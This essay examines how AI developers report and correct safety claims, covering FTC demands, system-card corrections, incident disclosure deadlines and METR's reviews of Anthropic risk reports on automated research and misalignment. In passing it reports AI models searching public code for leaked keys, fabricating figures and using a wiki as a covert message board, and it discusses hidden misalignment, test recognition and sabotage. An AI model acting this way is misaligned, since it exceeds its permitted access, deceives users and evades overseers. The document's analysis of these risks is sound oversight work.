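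On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI *civil investigative demands*, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*. They ask for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy. Investigators could use these to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. Curi's source said the FTC also plans to compel executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

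Brinsa says the FTC will ask METR, among other organisations, for information. This could help investigators, but it may also make developers more careful about what they show evaluators.

A spokesperson for the FTC confirmed the demands to CBS News and declined to comment further. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and an investigation can end without a case.

Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT is. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counts eight states and notes that Florida had sued in June. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The allegations are still unproven. Because the suit concerns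 the safety of a consumer product, even a win for the states might not settle how courts would treat a misleading evaluation in a system card.

### Correcting a system card

Lawsuits take years, and readers need to know about an error long before a court decides who was responsible. A journal can retract a paper against its author's wishes. A developer is both the author and the publisher of its system card, so an outside evaluator can publish a disagreement but cannot withdraw the card.

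COPE's three kinds of notice would suit system cards well. Suppose a card reports that a model completed 8 of 50 dangerous tasks, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 13. After the release, an engineer discovers that the scoring program counted some successes as failures. If the true number is 9, the developer can issue a correction. If checking the logs will take a month, it should publish an expression of concern straight away. If the true number is 15, it should retract the conclusion that the model fell below the threshold, whether or not anyone was to blame.

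The developer should give the corrected card a new version number and date, and keep the old text online with the changes marked. Otherwise outsiders would have to rely on archived copies to prove what the first version said, as Zhu did with some safety frameworks.

Developers can notify people more easily than journals can. An editor does not know who has read an article, while a developer has contact details for the businesses that pay to use its model. It could email them, as Workado had to do, and tell the evaluators and government institutes that received the original results. It should also check its own later cards, because an error about one model may undermine a later claim that the next model is no more dangerous. COPE similarly asks journals to retract a review article if its conclusions depend on retracted work.

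A developer that retracts a safety conclusion should also reconsider the release. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or restrict access within hours. If it has let people download the model, it can warn them but cannot take the copies back. A developer planning to make a model downloadable therefore has a stronger reason to let outsiders check the results beforehand.

### How quickly to tell people

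OpenAI has set itself deadlines for disclosing safety incidents, and similar deadlines could work for errors in system cards. On 16 September 2026 it disclosed six cases in which its models had misbehaved. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then made up earnings figures it could not find. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that any employee can now flag a suspected incident, which safety staff then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to report an incident that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, which will mostly involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed target. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if overruled.

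Twelve business days is very fast for a journal but still a noticeable delay in AI. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, so that wait would have covered nearly a quarter of the model's time as the company's newest.

The main weakness is that OpenAI decides which track an incident belongs on, and can put an embarrassing one on the track without a deadline. Some of the six cases were also old when OpenAI disclosed them, with the earliest dating from October 2025, about 11 months before its disclosure. The company could reduce this problem by publishing when staff first flagged each incident and which track they chose. It says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would serve the same purpose as a journal's expression of concern.

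The law would not cover every case if OpenAI missed its targets. In September the company confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes a similar point about the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The wiki incident did not clearly involve either.

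Developers may also fear that admitting an error will help someone sue them. Regulators could reduce the penalty for a company that corrects an error promptly and keeps the original records. ORI's past cases offer some support for this approach, since researchers who admitted misconduct were less likely to lose their funding. But a company should not escape a penalty if it corrects a result only after a journalist has found the mistake.

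### Banning a company from government contracts

The nearest equivalent of debarment for an AI developer would be a ban on selling to the federal government. Under existing rules, an agency can debar a contractor for making false statements, among other grounds, usually for no more than three years. It may use the ban only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

An agency that bought a model because of a false safety claim would have good reason to distrust the seller's next claim. A ban could also cost a large developer far more than a $1 million fine, but it would do little to a company that sells mainly to the public.

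The ban may be too severe to use. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and an agency may have spent years building its systems around one of them. Removing that model could interrupt important work and leave the agency with fewer suppliers. The rules let an agency head keep buying from a debarred company for a compelling reason. A company that knows the government depends on it may expect such an exception, and would then have little reason to take the threat of a ban seriously.

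Officials could also exclude a company for reasons unrelated to its honesty. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The department used a different power from debarment, but the dispute shows why officials should have to identify a specific false statement and let the company respond before banning it over a safety claim.

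A lighter penalty could work like ORI's supervision plans. For two or three years, the agency could buy the company's new models only if an outside evaluator had repeated the main safety tests and certified the results. The agency would keep its supplier, and the public would get better evidence. Under its Application Integrity Policy, the FDA makes a similar demand of drug companies whose data it no longer trusts. Officials would be more likely to impose this penalty than a full ban, so developers would have more reason to expect it.

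A penalty on the company can still leave the people responsible unpunished. If a manager orders her staff to hide a bad score, banning the company from government contracts may put hundreds of blameless colleagues out of work while she moves to a competitor. Federal rules partly address this by letting agencies debar individuals who took part in a contractor's misconduct, or who knew or had reason to know of it. But a personal ban would matter little to someone whose next job doesn't involve government work.

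A regulator could also make a named officer responsible for each system card. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI executive who faced the same risk would have a strong reason to ask how her staff had produced a score. She might also ask lawyers to make every sentence so cautious that readers learned nothing from it. The regulator could limit this by having her certify only checkable facts, such as the model version, the number of runs, every score and the date of each test.

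## A test case: Anthropic's risk reports under outside review

In February 2026 Anthropic published the first risk report under the third version of its safety framework. One danger it covers is automated research. AI models might speed up science and engineering so much that they upset the balance of power within or between countries, and a model with dangerous aims of its own might cause a catastrophe directly. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it thought Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all the work that research in key fields requires.

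Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey in detail. Nobody has accused Anthropic of misconduct over it. The survey makes a good test case because outsiders know what the company published and a fair amount about the answers behind it.

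### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked the employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven of the 16 chose it. Anthropic then messaged only the five who had not, to clarify what they had meant.

Some of them had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and others became more doubtful about the model on reflection. Four of the five ended up below 50 per cent. The fifth never gave a direct answer, although Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the risk report, the company wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

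| | "Unlikely" (under 50%) | Any other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, by METR's count | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic's sentence implies | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Five of 16 is 31 per cent, but the published sentence implies zero. METR called the sentence "not accurate" and suggested reporting the middle row of the table instead.

The 31 per cent figure is also wrong, since some of the five had misunderstood the question. But a company that follows up only with people who gave alarming answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose each of the 16 had a one in five chance of changing their answer after a conversation, whatever they first said. If Anthropic messaged only the five, it would expect one to change, leaving four alarming answers. If it messaged everyone, it would also expect about two of the other eleven to change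 (11 × 0.2 = 2.2), making about six. In the real survey, four of the five changed their answers. If the wording confused that many of them, it may have confused some of the other eleven too.

METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges.

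Even a genuine zero would have been weak evidence. If 16 people chosen at random from a large staff all say no, as many as 17 per cent of the staff could still disagree, because a sample of 16 would miss all of the dissenters about 5 per cent of the time (0.83^16). The bigger problem is that the lowest answer, "unlikely", covers everything from no chance to 49 per cent. If all 16 had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. For a severe danger, a reviewer may need to know whether the chance is above 1 per cent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

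The survey's wording may also have nudged respondents. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a stricter level of protection in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated these as minor issues.

It is also doubtful whether employees can judge this at all. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19 per cent. That mistake would make a model look more capable than it is, so it does not suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6. Brinsa reports that in informal polls this October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR thought the company was improving its models about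 twice as fast as before. Personal speed and company progress are different things, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to base a safety claim on staff impressions.

### Whether the summary could count as falsification

If the federal misconduct rule applied to Anthropic's survey, a committee could easily establish the first element, a research record, because both the risk report and the system card for Opus 4.6 would qualify.

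Anthropic had disclosed the five first answers in the system card. Someone who read only the risk report would not have learned of them, but the company had not removed them from the record, so the omission is much harder to call falsification.

The missing answer is a stronger candidate. Anthropic counted a person who had not directly answered as a no, and reported the result as true of all 16. A committee could reasonably decide that this misrepresented the data, though only by one answer. The question had also asked employees about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, and Anthropic left out that word when it published the result. This made the result sound slightly stronger, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may think that large ones would.

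A finding of misconduct would also require a significant departure from accepted practice. Academic survey researchers normally report missing answers separately, and many would object to re-questioning only the people on one side. But Anthropic was asking its own staff for a forecast, and AI developers have no agreed rules for such surveys. Even by academic standards, one miscounted answer in a survey whose first results were already public looks more like carelessness than a significant departure.

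The mental state would be even harder to establish. Whoever wrote the sentence may have known about the fifth person and sincerely believed that this person was answering a different question. If so, the dispute is over how to interpret an unclear reply, and the federal rule does not count honest differences of opinion as misconduct. Anthropic's later conduct supports that reading. It gave METR the survey questions and volunteered that one person had never directly answered. Someone trying to hide the missing answer would be unlikely to disclose it to a reviewer who planned to publish.

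That conduct is not conclusive, because people can be more careful with a reviewer than they were with the public. A committee would want the original messages, the first survey responses and the drafts of the risk report, and it would interview the five employees. If the messages showed a manager telling them which answer the company needed, the case for deception would be much stronger. But on the evidence now public, an honest simplification is more likely than deception, so an accusation would fail even under the lowest of the three legal standards.

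METR expected Anthropic to correct both the count and the missing word, so it wrote two versions of its review. The first covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the second assumes the corrections were made. METR recommends reading the first. METR describes the corrections only as expected, so its documents do not show whether Anthropic made them.

### Why METR still found the evidence inadequate

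METR did not need to know who had written the sentence or why in order to assess the argument. It picked out five notable claims and rated the reasoning and information behind them. Even after allowing for the corrections, it found significant problems with the reasoning for three of the five, including the conclusion that the risk was very low. It called none of the problems critical, its term for a problem serious enough to make it reject the conclusion.

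Two of these problems do not involve the survey data. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field, assuming that models would automate AI research before they could automate dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

The other, more serious gap is that Anthropic had argued that the model could not *fully* automate research, but AI could speed up research enormously without doing all of it. Suppose researchers spend 10 per cent of their time deciding what to work on and 90 per cent carrying it out. If AI makes only the second part ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days. The company would then be working more than five times as fast, even though none of its models could fully automate research. An auditor could miss this problem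 even after confirming all 16 survey answers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared details such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

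METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model before anyone outside the company had used it, so evidence from later use came too late to support that decision. Months of uneventful use can show that the decision turned out well without showing that the company had good grounds for it. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

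### The eight claims of August

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic set out a much more explicit argument about misalignment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought its arguments would probably still support the old rating of "very low" but chose "low" because of its uncertainty.

The argument has eight main claims, which Anthropic states with varying confidence. In the table, *pervasive* misalignment means that a model has bad aims in most situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment means that it has them only in some.

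| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The misalignment it knows about should cause little harm |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe context-dependent misalignment that it has missed should cause little harm |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
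| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment it has missed |
| 7 | It has considered the dangers well enough |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately builds in bad aims is low |

A critic can use this structure to look for weak points in the argument. Claim 3, for example, has four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic says that two of these make hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely", that the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

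As with clues to misconduct, this works only if the four lines of support are largely independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts with a 20 per cent chance that a model has hidden bad aims, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each line is three times as likely to turn up if the model has no such aims. Four independent lines would change the odds to 1 to 324, or about 0.3 per cent. But if a model could hide its aims from Anthropic's tests, earlier models might have done so too, and several lines could fail at once. If all four together were only as strong as one, the odds would be 1 to 12, or about 8 per cent. Checking whether Anthropic had reported its test scores correctly could not settle how independent the lines are.

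In its list of limitations, Anthropic admits several weaknesses of this kind: claim 1 may be wrong, relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made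 no redactions.

On their reading, the argument depends mostly on claim 1. This is a concern because developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last, so an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous may be sound when it is made but useless a year later.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result from such methods is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a high risk at 10 per cent, and the methods would produce a reassuring result 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low and 70 per cent if it were high. After a reassuring result, the reader should still put the chance at nearly 8 per cent, even if Anthropic reported every result honestly.

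### Just under two

METR's review of 5 November again concerned automated research. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since February, and now considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its work. This change partly addresses METR's complaint about full automation. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the revised early-warning threshold.

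The public version of the report said "not yet by a factor of 2", but METR calculated from the private version that a leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa notes METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If an estimate is that close to the threshold and could be wrong in either direction, the chance that the threshold has been crossed may not be far below one half. Anthropic believes its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance but does not make it small.

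The same weakness appeared in February. An employee who saw a 45 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have counted that as a no. In August, Anthropic reported a substantial chance that AI had doubled the pace of research as "not yet". In both cases the company seems to have treated "probably not" as enough to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. That is close to the right standard for deciding whether a person has committed misconduct, but an early-warning threshold is meant to make people prepare before they are sure.

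Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' review of the July models. After reading their companion assessment of the company in October, she thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", Mowshowitz reports.

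Full access to the records might not end this disagreement. In the companion assessment, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Investigators can sequester a laptop to find out whether someone changed a spreadsheet, but that helps much less when everyone has the same numbers and disagrees about what they mean.

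### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers have known for years that the argument in a safety case can be unsound. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod in the years just before the crash.

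Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the loss for the British government. In his 2009 report he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger from the pipe and prevented the crash. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave criticised the company for not telling the ministry how many it had left unresolved, but his other main criticisms did not depend on anyone having been dishonest.

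METR treated a period without major incidents as evidence about Opus 4.6, which resembles assuming that an aircraft must be safe because it has flown for decades. For automated research, the inference is fairly strong. So many people were using the model that someone would probably have noticed and said so if it could have automated a whole field of research. The inference is much weaker for sabotage, which might be rare and which a capable model might hide. The Nimrod carried the hot pipe for many years before the fire, so a much shorter period without a major incident should not reassure anyone very much.

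In other ways Anthropic compares well. It publishes the main weaknesses of its argument, and it raised its risk rating when it became less certain. METR also challenged the reasoning in public, whereas QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, had supported BAE's work without checking it properly.

A sound argument can still rest on a safeguard that isn't working. In its February report, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests in real time among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. In August, the company disclosed that those filters had not been running on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That does not mean any contractor was trying to build a weapon. But to find the gap, a reviewer would have had to check whether the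 filters were on, because neither the report's logic nor its test scores gave any reason to suspect it.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename its safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to confirm that an aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand. Anthropic's August risk report has a similar name, but it is 186 pages long.
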